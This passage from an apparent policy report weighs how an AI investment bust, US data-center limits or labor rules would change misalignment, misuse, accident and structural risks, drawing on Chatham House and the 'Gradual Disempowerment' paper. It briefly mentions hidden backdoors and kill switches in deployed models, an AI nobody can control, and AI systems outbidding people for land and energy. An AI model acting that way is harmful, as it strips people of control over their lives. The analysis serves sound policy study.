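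Chatham House expects that in a bust, American companies would retreat to wealthy customers and government contracts, leaving much of the world to cheaper Chinese models. China's mix of state and private funding would partly protect its developers from the financial turmoil. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure of one lab would matter more in the United States.

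China could win those customers without ever having the best model. Countries that built Chinese AI into their power grids and ministries would find it expensive to switch. Chatham House also warns of spying, hidden backdoors and kill switches. This would increase structural risk, but we can infer little from it about which country would first build a model that nobody can control.

A smaller US buildout might also make the race less intense. Governments justify their spending by pointing to rivals, as the American, British and European governments did when Japan launched its computing project in 1982. If the United States built less, Chinese officials who wanted to go slowly would have a better case. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the two countries keep racing even though both have expressed concern about the risks.

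But the same limits could make each lab less careful by narrowing the gap between labs. A lab that is nine months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first, while a lab that is two months ahead would lose its lead. The Chinese government would also have little reason to slow its own AI development in response to a moratorium prompted by electricity bills. The limits could therefore either increase or reduce racing, and the evidence for both effects is mostly analogies.

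A freeze on building data centers would therefore reduce misalignment risk most if American labs could use the delay without worrying about China. It would have little effect on the risk of accidents, because companies could keep using AI in existing data centers. But it would make those data centers more valuable, which would strengthen the few companies that own most of them.

### Labor rules and workers' bargaining power

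If labor rules slowed the use of AI but not research, misalignment risk would stay roughly the same. Labs might have more chips for research, because they would need fewer to serve businesses. They would also see fewer of the small failures in everyday use that help them anticipate larger ones. Misuse would hardly change, since employment law would not stop criminals from using downloaded models.

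Accidents should become rarer where a person keeps real control. If the electricity company had to keep its engineers, one of them might catch the fault. But people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to trust it too much, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. A rule that kept engineers on the payroll without giving them time to check the system's decisions would prevent few accidents.

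The largest effect would probably be on structural risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and people's votes and purchases matter less as they have less money and influence.

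In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and the government depends on taxing that income. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits could ignore its citizens without losing much revenue. Unions would lose leverage because employers could replace strikers with AI. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse these changes.

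Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity in economic statistics, so voters might not object until they had little power left.

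Labor rules could slow this process, but they protect income better than they protect bargaining power. Suppose AI could do all the work of an insurance claims office and a law protected the clerks' jobs. The clerks would still be paid, but unlike dockworkers, they couldn't halt the work by striking. To preserve their leverage, the law would have to require humans to do work that the company needed. Companies and countries without such a law would have lower costs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist AI to lose out to those who don't.

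A bust would delay more capable AI, but it would also give employers a reason to replace staff with the AI they already had. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. The fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fits this idea, but it also fits several others.

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument and does not claim to have measured the process it describes. It reports that labor's share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so that figure showed no sign of disempowerment when the paper was written. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A bust could interrupt that progress and might give people time to change taxes or spread ownership of AI companies. But employers could take years to make full use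 of existing models, so workers might keep losing influence even if AI stopped improving.

### The scenarios side by side

The table compares each scenario to a world with no slowdown, up to the point where AI reaches the same level of capability. The last column separates what researchers have measured from conjecture.

| Risk | Worldwide bust | US-only building limits | Labor rules | Evidence |
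|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Lower if safety work survives, higher if it doesn't | Slightly lower, unless a closer race makes labs less careful | About the same | Models estimate the delay; its effect on risk is conjecture |
| Misuse | More years of exposure, but defenders may get longer warning | More years of exposure and perhaps shorter warning | About the same | Tests measure abilities and the open-weight gap; the chance of catastrophe is conjecture |
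| Accident | Fewer new uses, but less testing of each | Little change | Lower where people keep real control | Airline data support the harm from cost-cutting; the rest is conjecture |
| Structural | Fewer owners, perhaps state control and unrest | Stronger owners of existing sites; unclear effect on racing | Lower for a time, if people still do necessary work | Chip ownership and supply are measured; disempowerment and the effects of state control are conjecture |
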